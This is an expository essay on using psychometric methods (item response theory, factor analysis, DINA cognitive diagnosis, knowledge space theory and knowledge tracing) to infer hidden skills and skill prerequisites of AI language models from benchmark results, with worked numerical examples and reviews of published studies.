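# Inferring hidden skills and their prerequisites in AI models from evaluation results

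## The question, the data and the basic terms

Psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension or skill at algebra, from people's answers to test questions. Over the past century, psychometricians have developed statistical methods to estimate, from a table of right and wrong answers, how able each test taker is, how hard each question is, which separate skills the questions require and, under stronger assumptions, which skills depend on which. AI developers and outside evaluators now have very large tables of the same kind. They run language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on thousands of questions grouped into standard tests called benchmarks, and mostly report the average score. Some researchers have started applying psychometric methods to these tables to find out which skills a model has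 and how those skills build on one another.

Knowing which skills a model lacks would help a developer whose model fails half of a mathematics benchmark decide what to train next, which the average score can't do. Testing also costs money, and a good statistical model of the questions lets an evaluator skip most of them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to eight safety benchmarks and found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several of them, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. Those benchmarks score behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests; earlier studies had shrunk capability benchmarks to 1–3% of their questions. The most ambitious hope is for early warning. If a hazardous ability, such as advanced help with cyberattacks, depends on simpler skills, evaluators who know the order might anticipate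 it before they test for it.

### Four models and six questions

Suppose someone earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) use this problem in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* to separate two skills. The first, setting up, is turning the story into the expression 12 × (50/60). The second, calculating, is evaluating that expression to get 10. They test each skill alone, by asking only for the expression or by giving the expression and asking for its value, and they also pose the whole problem.

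The table below shows invented results of such a test for four models. An item is a single question or task that gets a score, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A response matrix is a table with a row for each model and a column for each item.

| Model | Calculate 1 | Calculate 2 | Set up 1 | Set up 2 | Whole problem 1 | Whole problem 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
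| M1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| M2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| M3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| M4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |

Three of the models have the same average score but differ in their skills. M1 can do the arithmetic but cannot set up a problem, and M2 has the opposite weakness, so more arithmetic practice might help M2 but would probably not help M1. M4 solves a whole problem that even M3 gets wrong, although it fails both set-up items, which suggests that it made a lucky guess or memorised the answer in training.

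The columns are informative too. Three models pass the first calculation and only one passes each whole problem, so the whole problems look harder. The two set-up columns are identical, as we would expect if both depended on a single skill. In a grant application on Manifund, a website for funding projects, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova proposed using this kind of match. A model that lacks a capability should do badly on every question that requires it, so questions that models pass and fail together probably share a requirement. With four models the evidence is weak, since two columns with two passes each would match by chance one time in six. Real matrices are much bigger, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 192 models and 5,255 items.

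### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory (IRT) turns these impressions into estimates. It gives every model a latent ability, written θ (theta), which is an unobserved number that analysts estimate from the answers and then use to explain them. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

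The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes it half the time, and its discrimination, a, determines how sharply the pass rate rises with ability around that point.

For an item with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1, a model at θ = 0 has a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (0 − 1) = −1.5. Since σ(−1.5) is 0.18, the model passes 18% of the time. A model at θ = 1 passes 50% of the time, and one at θ = 2 passes 82%. If the discrimination were 0.5, the same three models would pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so the item would distinguish them much less clearly.

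*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the two-parameter version, a simpler one and a richer one to the same data. The simpler version gives all items the same discrimination. The richer version adds a floor c for answers that even a very weak model gets right, P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With four answer options and c = 0.25, the model at θ = 0 would pass 39% of the time instead of 18%. On all eight of their benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the assumption of equal discrimination, and the floor for guessing brought almost no improvement.

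The data cannot determine where zero lies on the ability scale or how long a unit is, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and every b while halving every a. Analysts therefore set the zero and the unit by convention, usually by giving the tested models an average θ of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A θ of 2 then means two standard deviations above the average of that particular collection of models, and it has no fixed relation to a θ of 2 from another collection.

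A latent ability also differs from an average because it can depend on which items a model passed, not only on how many. Once the item properties are known, the two-parameter estimate depends on a model's row only through the sum of the discriminations of the items it passed. If the calculation items had a = 1.5 and the set-up items a = 0.8, M1 would have a sum of 3.0 and M2 a sum of 1.6, so M1 would get the higher ability estimate even though the two averages are the same. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a score is an inference whose meaning depends on the theory of capability behind it.

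Whatever the items' discriminations, a single θ per model cannot represent the fact that M1 and M2 are good at different things. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) addresses this by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of success. Other methods replace θ with a list of skills and rely on a Q-matrix, a table of the skills each item requires.

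### What a model did and what it can do

All of these estimates start from what models did on a test, but people usually want to know what the models can do. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, have long distinguished performance from competence in this way. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines. One of its examples is a baby who drops a toy. This doesn't show that babies don't know that things fall, because they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments that need no hand control, they stare longer at objects that float without support.

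Word problems are a close parallel. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, openly available models from 2024, first requiring an immediate answer and then letting them write out their reasoning. On average over four models, written reasoning raised accuracy by 58.7 percentage points on pure calculation but by only 6.7 points on set-up items with letters in place of numbers. So a 0 in one of the calculation columns can become a 1 when the same model is allowed to write out its reasoning.

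Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, build it into their definition. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks and do not assume that the model is an agent. They identify the model with its core function, which turns a text into scores for the possible next pieces of text, so the prompt, the sampling method and any attached software count as background conditions. The claim "this model can calculate 12 × (50/60)" is therefore incomplete without those conditions.

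Jo and Wilson think an evaluator can't treat all this as noise and average it away with more questions. Classical test theory, the oldest psychometric model, treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. But they argue that phrasing, settings and context shift AI systems' results systematically. A benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, often from the same few writers, so adding questions leaves the shift in place. In one example, from *Skill Issue* (2026), three small models played abstract games such as Nim with the instructions in different languages. The positions and legal moves stayed the same, yet the models did best on average in English, and Hebrew was consistently among their weakest languages.

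A single answer is even weaker evidence. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), one failed item is not enough to diagnose a problem, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unstable output or a scoring program that misread the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that one success does not establish a capacity either, as M4's surprising 1 illustrates.

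### Three claims about order

Saying that skill A comes "before" skill B can mean that A is easier, that A usually appears first, or that B requires A.

"Easier" is a claim about pass rates, so a response matrix is enough to test it. Cheng and colleagues found that models answering immediately made fewer errors in setting up problems than in calculating, the reverse of what most people would guess from school. The finding is limited to those models under that elicitation. Even within one matrix, which of two items is easier can depend on the model's ability, θ. Suppose one item has discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 1.2. The second has the higher difficulty, yet a model at θ = 0 passes it 35% of the time and the first only 18% of the time. At θ = 2, a model passes the first 82% of the time and the second 60%.

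Showing that one skill appears before another requires testing a model repeatedly during training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) follows OLMo 2, an open model, through its training. The model scored above 80% on every kind of grammar item within 25 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). It took at least 300 billion tokens to score consistently above chance on false-belief tasks, which require predicting what a person with mistaken information will think. The paper allows that grammar may be required for the false-belief tasks, but the timing alone cannot establish that. The long gap does show that grammar was not sufficient.

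"B needs A" is the strongest of the claims, and it can mean two things. A may be necessary for using B, as calculating is for solving a word problem. Or A may be necessary for learning B, as a child might have to count on her fingers to learn addition but never do it again afterward. On the first reading, if there are no lucky guesses or careless slips, every model that passes B must also pass A, so A will be at least as easy as B and appear no later. But A can be easier than B or appear earlier without B needing A. For the models above, setting up a word problem was easier than calculating, but working out 12 × (50/60) doesn't require setting up a word problem.

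Interfering with A and observing the effect on B helps show whether B needs A. Cheng and colleagues did something similar inside Llama 3. They copied the model's internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y into a run on a problem whose answer was 5 + 3. When they copied the state from the middle layers, where the choice of operation first appears, the model's favoured answer changed from 8 to 2 (5 − 3). The calculation therefore followed the set-up it received. This is good evidence that the model solves simple problems by setting up the calculation and then carrying it out. However, the model may also reach right answers in other ways, such as recalling a familiar problem, and a model with a calculator would not need to do the arithmetic itself.

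### What counts as a sequence of answers

Pupils learn while they answer questions, so school data can show the order in which they learn skills. Knowledge tracing, which estimates how a learner's mastery changes over a sequence of answers, depends on this learning. For AI models, "sequence" can mean three different things.

It may mean successive questions to a frozen model, one whose developers have finished training it and no longer change its internal numbers. If each question starts a new conversation, the model is as able at the hundredth question as at the first, and the order of the questions makes no difference. Only the evaluator's estimate of the model's ability improves. To improve that estimate, adaptive testing always picks a next question that the model has about an even chance of passing, since the result is then most informative. Within a single conversation, earlier questions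 can influence later answers, but the influence ends with the conversation, so this kind of sequence can't show a model acquiring a lasting skill.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during a training run. Testing these checkpoints in order can show how the model's skills change, and is the nearest equivalent to testing the same pupil every term. The OLMo 2 result comes from checkpoints.

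The last possibility is a series of releases, such as GPT-4 followed by GPT-5. Skills do appear along such a series, but it doesn't follow a single learner, because a new release can differ from the one before in size, training data, training method and the tools that come with it. Comparing releases is like comparing a school's graduating classes from year to year. Their results might improve in arithmetic first and in word problems two years later without any pupil having learned the two in that order. Outsiders often have to use releases anyway, because the companies with the most capable models seldom publish their checkpoints.

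## Statistical models of skill and order, and what they can identify

A statistical model with a single latent ability can't represent that M1 is good at calculating and M2 at setting up problems, so psychometricians have developed statistical models with several skills. Factor analysis and multidimensional IRT treat a skill as a matter of degree, while cognitive diagnosis treats it as something a test taker either has or lacks. Knowledge space theory describes which combinations of skills can occur, and knowledge tracing follows a skill over time.

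### Factor analysis and multidimensional IRT

People who do well on one school test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis accounts for such correlations with a few latent variables called factors. If analysts rescale every score to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a test taker's score on test j is

x_j = λ_j1 f_1 + λ_j2 f_2 + … + e_j.

The f's are the test taker's positions on the factors. The λ's (lambdas) are the test's loadings, which measure how strongly its score depends on each factor, and e_j is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. The method assumes that these specific parts are unrelated across tests, so only the factors produce correlations. It produces a table of loadings, which analysts can then use to estimate each test taker's position on each factor.

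With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. An analyst who sees only the correlations can recover the first loading, because 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 is 0.64, which is its square. With only two tests this is impossible, because the single correlation of 0.56 fits loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 but also loadings of 0.9 and about 0.62. Statisticians call parameters unidentifiable when different values predict exactly the same data. Testing more people doesn't help, because it only measures the 0.56 more precisely.

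Adding a second factor creates a new problem. In the two invented sets of loadings below, each pair of numbers gives a test's loadings on the first and second factors.

| Test | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.80, 0 | 0.57, 0.57 |
| Setting up | 0, 0.80 | 0.57, −0.57 |
| Whole problems | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.71, 0 |

Both solutions predict a correlation of 0 between calculating and setting up, and of 0.40 between either skill and whole problems. In solution 1 the factors are calculating and setting up. In solution 2 they are a general ability at word problems and a tendency to be better at calculating than at setting up. No amount of data can distinguish the two solutions, because the second is the first with its axes turned by 45 degrees. Gu and Xu (2019), in *Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models*, mention a common remedy, requiring for each factor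 a test that depends on that factor alone. The analyst has to decide which tests those are.

Multidimensional IRT applies the same idea to right and wrong answers. With two abilities, the two-parameter formula becomes

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d),

where d is higher for easier items. The formula gives each test taker a position on every ability and each item a discrimination on every ability. It assumes that among test takers with the same abilities, those who pass one item are no more likely than the rest to pass another. The axes can turn here too. Khajah, in *Supercharging BKT with Multidimensional Generalizable IRT and Skill Discovery*, describes standard IRT as static, because it takes a student's knowledge to be fixed throughout the test. For a frozen AI model that assumption is simply true.

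### Cognitive diagnosis and the DINA model

Cognitive diagnosis gives each test taker a mastery profile, a list of the skills it has and lacks. The basic version is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It starts from a Q-matrix, which for the invented word-problem test looks like this:

| Items | Calculating | Setting up |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Set up 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
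| Whole problem 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

Let α_k be 1 if the test taker has skill k and 0 if not, and let q_jk be the Q-matrix entry for item j and skill k. Then

ξ_j = α_1^(q_j1) × α_2^(q_j2) × …,

where 0⁰ counts as 1. The product ξ_j (xi) is 1 if the test taker has every skill that the item requires, and 0 if even one is missing. The chance of a right answer is 1 − s_j in the first case and g_j in the second. Here s_j is the item's slip, the chance of failing it despite having the skills, and g_j is its guess, the chance of passing it without them.

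Gu and Xu (2017) state the other assumptions in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*. Skills that an item doesn't require can't make up for a missing required skill. Having all the required skills must make a correct answer more likely, so 1 − s_j is greater than g_j. Answers to different items are independent among test takers with the same profile. Analysts use a response matrix and a Q-matrix to estimate each item's slip and guess, the share of test takers with each profile, and the probability that a particular test taker has a particular profile.

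M1 passed both calculation items and failed the other four. Suppose that every item has a slip of 0.10 and a guess of 0.20, and that the four possible profiles are equally common. A model that can only calculate would produce M1's answers with probability 0.9² × 0.8⁴, or 0.332. A model with neither skill would do so with probability 0.2² × 0.8⁴, or 0.016, and for the other two profiles the probability is below 0.001. The probability that M1 can calculate but not set up problems is therefore 95%. M4 passed one calculation item and one whole problem, and the same method gives a 63% chance that it has neither skill and a 36% chance that it can only calculate. Under DINA, M4's surprising success on a whole problem was therefore probably a guess.

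These results depend on the Q-matrix, which somebody has to write. Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, think schools rarely use cognitive diagnosis mainly because experts have to read each question and judge which skills it needs. Language models can do some of this work, and other researchers have begun to use them to label items in benchmarks for language models. The quality of the labels varies. In one study that Tamboli and colleagues describe, the best language model agreed with a validated Q-matrix for a 20-item reading test more closely than any of the four human raters did. The other language models did worse than the humans, and in a repeat a year later, newer versions scored lower.

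### Whether a strong skill can make up for a weak one

In multidimensional IRT the abilities are added together, so a high θ₁ can offset a low θ₂. Such a formula is compensating. DINA is non-compensating, and so are some models with continuous abilities, such as the one that Embretson and Yang, in *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis*, developed for broad achievement tests. The simplest way to get this behaviour is to multiply the chances of completing each step:

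P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

The next table compares this with the compensating formula P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂). I set both difficulties to −0.88 so that the two formulas give the same probability for a model of average ability.

| Calculating (θ₁) | Setting up (θ₂) | Compensating | Non-compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | −2 | 50% | 23% |
| 4 | −4 | 50% | 4% |

At θ₂ = −2, a model sets up the problem correctly only 25% of the time. Under the multiplying formula, even perfect arithmetic can't raise its success on whole problems above 25%.

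Skills that a test taker has or lacks allow the same choice. The generalized DINA model, or G-DINA, gives each skill its own effect. Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, write it as a sum, which for an item with two skills is

P = β₀ + β₁α₁ + β₂α₂ + β₁₂α₁α₂.

In these examples, β₀ is 0.2. If β₁ and β₂ are 0 and β₁₂ is 0.7, neither skill helps without the other, and the formula is DINA with a guess of 0.2 and a slip of 0.1. If β₁ and β₂ are 0.3 and β₁₂ is 0.1, either skill alone raises the pass rate to 50% and both raise it to 90%. If β₁ and β₂ are 0.7 and β₁₂ is −0.7, either skill is enough for 90%. This last case is DINO, the "or" counterpart of DINA. Psychiatric researchers use it because any one of several disorders can cause the same symptom.

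Which formula is right depends on the task and on the elicitation. A word problem seems to call for "and", since it takes both skills, but attaching a calculator makes the second step an "or", because the model can either calculate the answer itself or use the tool. The data can distinguish the formulas only if some models are strong at one skill and weak at the other. If every model in the matrix is either good at both or bad at both, the formulas make nearly the same predictions. An evaluator who argues that a model can't carry out a dangerous task because it lacks one component skill assumes that nothing else can compensate for it, and would need models with uneven skills to check that assumption.

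### Knowledge spaces

DINA in its basic form allows every combination of skills. If some skills require others, certain combinations should never occur, and knowledge space theory starts from this idea. Its founders, Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, were dissatisfied with numerical scores. The SAT, an American college admission test, sorts people into a few dozen ordered categories, which they consider far too coarse to be useful. They wanted an assessment to find a learner's knowledge state, the exact set of problem types that the learner has mastered. (They call a problem type an "item", so a single item in their sense covers many test questions.)

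Take three items, A, B and C. Without restrictions there are 2³ = 8 possible states. If B requires A and C requires A, any state that contains B or C must also contain A. This rules out {B}, {C} and {B, C}, and five states remain:

∅, {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}.

*Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (Steiner and Hochweber, 2026) uses this form of the general rule: a set K of items is a state if it contains every prerequisite of each item in K. The structure also determines what a learner can master next. Someone in state {A} is ready for B or C, and someone in {A, B} is ready for C.

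Real structures are much larger. Doignon and Falmagne mention one for beginning algebra with as many as 650 items and many millions of states. An assessment can still find a learner's state in 25 to 35 questions, because each answer gives evidence about several items. A right answer on B, for instance, is also evidence that the learner has mastered A. The assessment has to treat this evidence as probabilistic, as DINA does, because learners slip and guess.

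The theory can also describe a skill that learners can reach by two routes. Suppose they can master C after A or after B. Then {A, C} and {B, C} are both states but {C} is not. An arrow from A to C or from B to C would be wrong, because C requires at least one of A and B but neither in particular. Doignon and Falmagne's definition of a knowledge space covers this case because it requires only that the union of any two states is also a state. If the intersection of any two states is a state as well, simple prerequisite arrows describe the whole structure. The two-route example doesn't meet this condition, because the intersection of {A, C} and {B, C} is {C}, which is not a state.

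Steiner and Hochweber distinguish prerequisites that the task itself imposes from those that a curriculum imposes. To find a line's equation from its graph, a pupil has to identify the slope and the intercept. Other items come first only because the school teaches them first, and there is no reason to expect the same order in a language model. Prerequisites are also hard to infer from descriptions of the items. Steiner and Hochweber tested six recent language models on four small prerequisite structures from Swiss mathematics teaching, asking which items a pupil could learn next. With descriptions only, the models named exactly the right set 61.3% of the time. Asking them to work out the prerequisites first raised this only to 62.8%, while giving them the prerequisites raised it to 96.3%. Some of the errors may not reflect poor reasoning, because a description need not reveal what a school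 chose to teach first.

### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing is the only one of these methods that expects the test taker to change. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, follows one skill at a time. Let m be the current probability that the learner has mastered the skill. After a right answer, Bayes' rule gives

m′ = m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g].

The learner then learns from the exercise with probability T, so the value for the next question is m″ = m′ + (1 − m′)T.

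Suppose the prior mastery is 0.30, the slip 0.10, the guess 0.20 and the learning rate 0.15. After one right answer, m′ is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, which is higher than the prior because the observer now knows more about the learner. The learning step then raises it to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15, or 0.71, to account for a change in the learner.

For a frozen model questioned in separate conversations, T is zero and the second increase disappears. The statistical model is then DINA with a single skill. A second right answer still raises the estimate from 0.66 to 0.90, and a third raises it to 0.98, but only because there is more evidence about a fixed fact. With T = 0, one right and one wrong answer leave the estimate of mastery at 0.19 in either order. With T = 0.15, right then wrong gives 0.35, while wrong then right gives 0.59, because the later success may reflect learning. If an analyst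 fits a positive learning rate to a frozen model's answers and the benchmark lists its easier questions last, the model will therefore appear to learn.

According to Khajah, the classic version also assumes that learners never forget a skill and that skills are independent, so success at one is no evidence about another. The first assumption fits real data poorly, and dropping it improves predictions. Because of the second, the classic version can't provide information about prerequisites. In *Predictive, Scalable and Interpretable Knowledge Tracing on Structured Domains*, Zhou, Bamler and colleagues (2024) introduced a model that estimates a network of prerequisites while it tracks each learner's knowledge. In this model, a learner's knowledge of a skill drifts over time toward a long-term level, and knowledge of the prerequisites raises that level. They tested it on three sets of records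 from mathematics websites, the largest with 247,606 learners and 26 million answers. But the influences of different prerequisites add up, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. A "prerequisite" in this network therefore helps with a skill but need not be essential to it. The estimates also rely on learners changing over time, which frozen AI models don't do.

Deep knowledge tracing, introduced in 2015, replaces the formulas with a neural network that takes the sequence of answers and predicts the next one. It can pick up connections between skills that nobody specified in advance, but it is harder to interpret than Bayesian knowledge tracing. The Bayesian model has slip, guess and learning rates, and anyone can work out how changing one of them affects the prediction. The network has many internal numbers, and Khajah points out that it is unclear how earlier practice influences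 its predictions through them. A developer deciding which skill to train next would get a prediction of future answers, but no explanation of which skills are lacking.

The gain in accuracy may also be smaller than it first looked. According to Khajah, later studies traced most of the early advantage to different ways of scoring the two methods. His own extended versions of Bayesian knowledge tracing came within 0.04 AUC of the best systems on seven of eight real datasets. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

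### What the answers can identify

In cognitive diagnosis, as in factor analysis, different parameter values sometimes predict exactly the same answers. For DINA with a known Q-matrix, if every mastery profile occurs among the test takers, Gu and Xu's 2017 paper proves that the parameters are identifiable exactly when three conditions hold:

- For each skill, at least one item requires that skill and no other.
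- At least three items require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill item per skill, no two skills have the same column in the rest of the Q-matrix.

The six-item word-problem test meets all three. A test with only whole problems fails the first, however many it has, because it can't distinguish a model that can only calculate from one that can only set up the calculation.

Gu and Xu simulated a test with one item for the first skill, one for the second and eight that require both. Nine items require each skill, but the test fails the third condition because the two skills' columns are identical across the last eight items. They simulated 100,000 test takers and found two sets of estimates with exactly the same likelihood. The guess rates of the two single-skill items were both 0.20 in one set and were 0.32 and 0.05 in the other, and the shares of the skill profiles also differed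 slightly. The eight items that require both skills only separate test takers who have both from everyone else. To distinguish among the rest, the analyst has four equations for five unknowns. Replacing one of the eight items with a second item for the first skill alone would satisfy the condition.

Gu and Xu showed in 2018 that the same three conditions are enough to recover an unknown Q-matrix along with the other parameters. In principle, this takes only 12 items for eight skills. The recovered columns have no names, so a person still has to look at the items and decide that one column means, for example, "calculating". The proof also assumes that DINA is the right kind of model and that the number of skills is known.

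The same paper shows that whether the parameters are identifiable can depend on whether the skills are related. Suppose each of two skills has just two items, both of which require it alone. If having one skill is unrelated to having the other, infinitely many sets of parameters fit the answers equally well. If the skills are related, the parameters are identifiable because each skill provides some information about the other. When the relation is weak, the estimates converge very slowly as the number of test takers grows.

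Prerequisites are one such relation, and they reduce the number of items a test needs. Gu and Xu's 2019 paper assumes that the Q-matrix is correct and respects the hierarchy, and that each skill has an item requiring only that skill and its prerequisites. Each item counts here toward the most advanced skill it requires in a chain. A skill with no links to others then needs three items, a skill at the start or end of a chain needs two, and a skill in the middle needs only one. A chain of six skills therefore needs eight items. These minimums assume unlimited data, and real tests need more.

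Even then, if skill B requires skill A, analysts can't tell from the data whether the Q-matrix should list an item as requiring B alone or both A and B. Every test taker with B also has A, so both versions make the same predictions. To recover an arbitrary hierarchy without knowing the Q-matrix, analysts need items that they already know require one skill each.

Gu and Xu also define skill A as a prerequisite of skill B if no test taker in the population has B without A. This is weaker than saying B can't exist without A. If every developer trained models on A first, A would count as a prerequisite of B even if a model could easily learn B without A.

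### One hundred models and two items

Suppose 100 AI models have each answered one item for skill A and one for skill B.

| | Pass B | Fail B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass A | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Fail A | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If the two results were unrelated, 12 of the 30 models that fail A (40%) would pass B, but only 2 do. This shortfall could mean that B needs A, but it doesn't prove it.

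A prerequisite with occasional slips does fit the table. Suppose 42.1% of models have both skills, 31.6% have only A and 26.3% have neither. Suppose also that no model can pass either item by guessing, and that models with the skill an item needs still fail it 5% of the time. The expected number of models that pass only B is then 100 × 0.421 × 0.05 × 0.95, which is 2, and the other three expected counts match the table as well. Under these assumptions, the two models that passed only B have both skills but slipped on A.

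A single ability with an easy item and a hard one fits just as well. If ability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both items have a discrimination of 3.1, with difficulties of −0.6 and 0.3, the two-parameter formula predicts about the same four numbers. In this version, no skill depends on another. Weak models usually fail both items, middling models usually pass only the easy one, and strong models usually pass both.

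The difference between the 32 models that pass only A and the 2 that pass only B adds no information beyond the pass totals. Because 70 models pass A and 40 pass B, the difference must be 30, as it would be for any two items with those totals. The only other information in the table is how strongly results on A and B are associated, and both explanations can reproduce that association.

Four items, two for each skill, would be enough to identify the chain from A to B within DINA. But a chain sorts test takers into three ordered groups, those with neither skill, those with only A and those with both. Renaming these groups low, middle and high ability leaves every probability the same. Templin and Bradshaw, in *Hierarchical diagnostic classification models*, introduced a statistical test for skill hierarchies and applied it to an English grammar exam, where a hierarchy described the data better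 than unrestricted skills did. The proposed hierarchy was a chain of three skills, with word-level rules first, then rules for linking parts of a text, then rules for forming words and phrases. This chain allows only four skill profiles, each containing all the skills of the one before. Von Davier and Haberman (2014) objected in *Hierarchical Diagnostic Classification Models Morphing into Unidimensional ‘Diagnostic’ Classification Models* that a model meant to diagnose separate skills had become a model of one dimension.

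I think the objection is right about chains but weaker for hierarchies that branch. If B and C both require A but not each other, some test takers will be in state {A, B} and others in {A, C}, and neither group is ahead of the other. A single ability can produce this pattern only by chance. A general ability and a hierarchy can also exist together. *A Sequential Higher Order Latent Structural Model for Hierarchical Attributes* combines the two, and in simulations where a hierarchy existed, the combined model classified test takers considerably better than a version with the general ability alone.

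The most direct way to test the chain from A to B is to take models that fail both items, train some only on skill A and others only on skill B, and retest all of them on both items. Three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | After training on A alone | After training on B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning B requires A | A improves, B need not | B stays low unless A improves too |
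| Both items measure one ability | Both improve | Both improve |
| The skills are separate but usually improve together | Only A improves | Only B improves |

If only A improves in the first group, a single shared ability can't be the whole explanation. If only B improves in the second group, learning B doesn't require A. If both improve after training on B, the result is harder to interpret. Practice at word problems includes practice at arithmetic, so A may have improved along the way, which fits the first two rows equally well. To find out whether using B requires A, researchers would take models with both skills, remove A by further training, and test whether the models still have B. If they do, A may still have been necessary for learning B.

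Training experiments are expensive, and outsiders often can't do them. A cheaper check is to add an item D that is as easy as A and discriminates as sharply, but tests something B shouldn't need. If a single ability explains all the results, D should behave like A, and about 2 models should pass B while failing D. If B needs A but not D, the number should be higher. Suppose that, of the 40 models that pass B, 6 fail D and only 2 fail A. That would suggest A is a prerequisite for B, but chance could easily produce such a gap. Evaluators would need many matched items for each skill before they could rely on this check.

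## Studies of finished models: how many hidden skills explain the scores

Before asking which skill depends on which, researchers need a rough idea of how many separate skills AI models have. Several groups have estimated this number by collecting the test results of many finished models and looking for hidden skills that explain them. Their estimates range from one to 70. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and tests they included.

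### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. Burnell and colleagues believed it was the first study of this kind. Most pairs of tasks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.56. A factor analysis produced three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance in scores. Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).

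The three factors accounted for most of the variance but reproduced the correlations badly. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how much better a statistical model explains the correlations than the assumption that there are none, was 0.70. Analysts usually want at least 0.90. RMSEA, a measure of the remaining misfit, was 0.26 and should be below about 0.08. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few AI models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and again found three factors.

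But the second analysis used the same 29 models, and two of them strongly affect its reasoning factor. They are the two largest variants of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the factor, while no other model scored above 1.1. They account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor may largely reflect OpenAI's further training.

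The factors were also related. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51, and larger models tended to score higher on all three factors. Instruction tuning, the extra training that InstructGPT received, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). A single ability would not easily explain why the same training is associated with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

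Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied far more models and arrived at a simpler answer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that they analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. The first component of human test scores typically explains 40–60%. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the factor general achievement rather than general intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

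### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applies the idea of a single ability in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so Epoch compares the benchmarks' difficulty using models tested on more than one. A model gets a higher ECI if it does well on harder benchmarks.

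A simplified version with invented scores shows how the linking works. It treats each benchmark as a single item in the IRT formula and sets every discrimination parameter to 1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Late | not tested | 73% |

The middle model's ability is 2 units above the difficulty of the old benchmark and 1 unit below that of the new one, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. The early model's ability equals the old benchmark's difficulty, and the late model's ability is 1 unit above the new benchmark's difficulty. The late model is therefore 4 units more able than the early model, although the two were never evaluated on the same benchmark.

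This works only if the middle model is about equally good at both kinds of task. If its developer trained it specifically for the new benchmark, that benchmark would look easier than it is, and the late model would look weaker than it is. Using many models to link the benchmarks reduces the error, unless they all have the same speciality.

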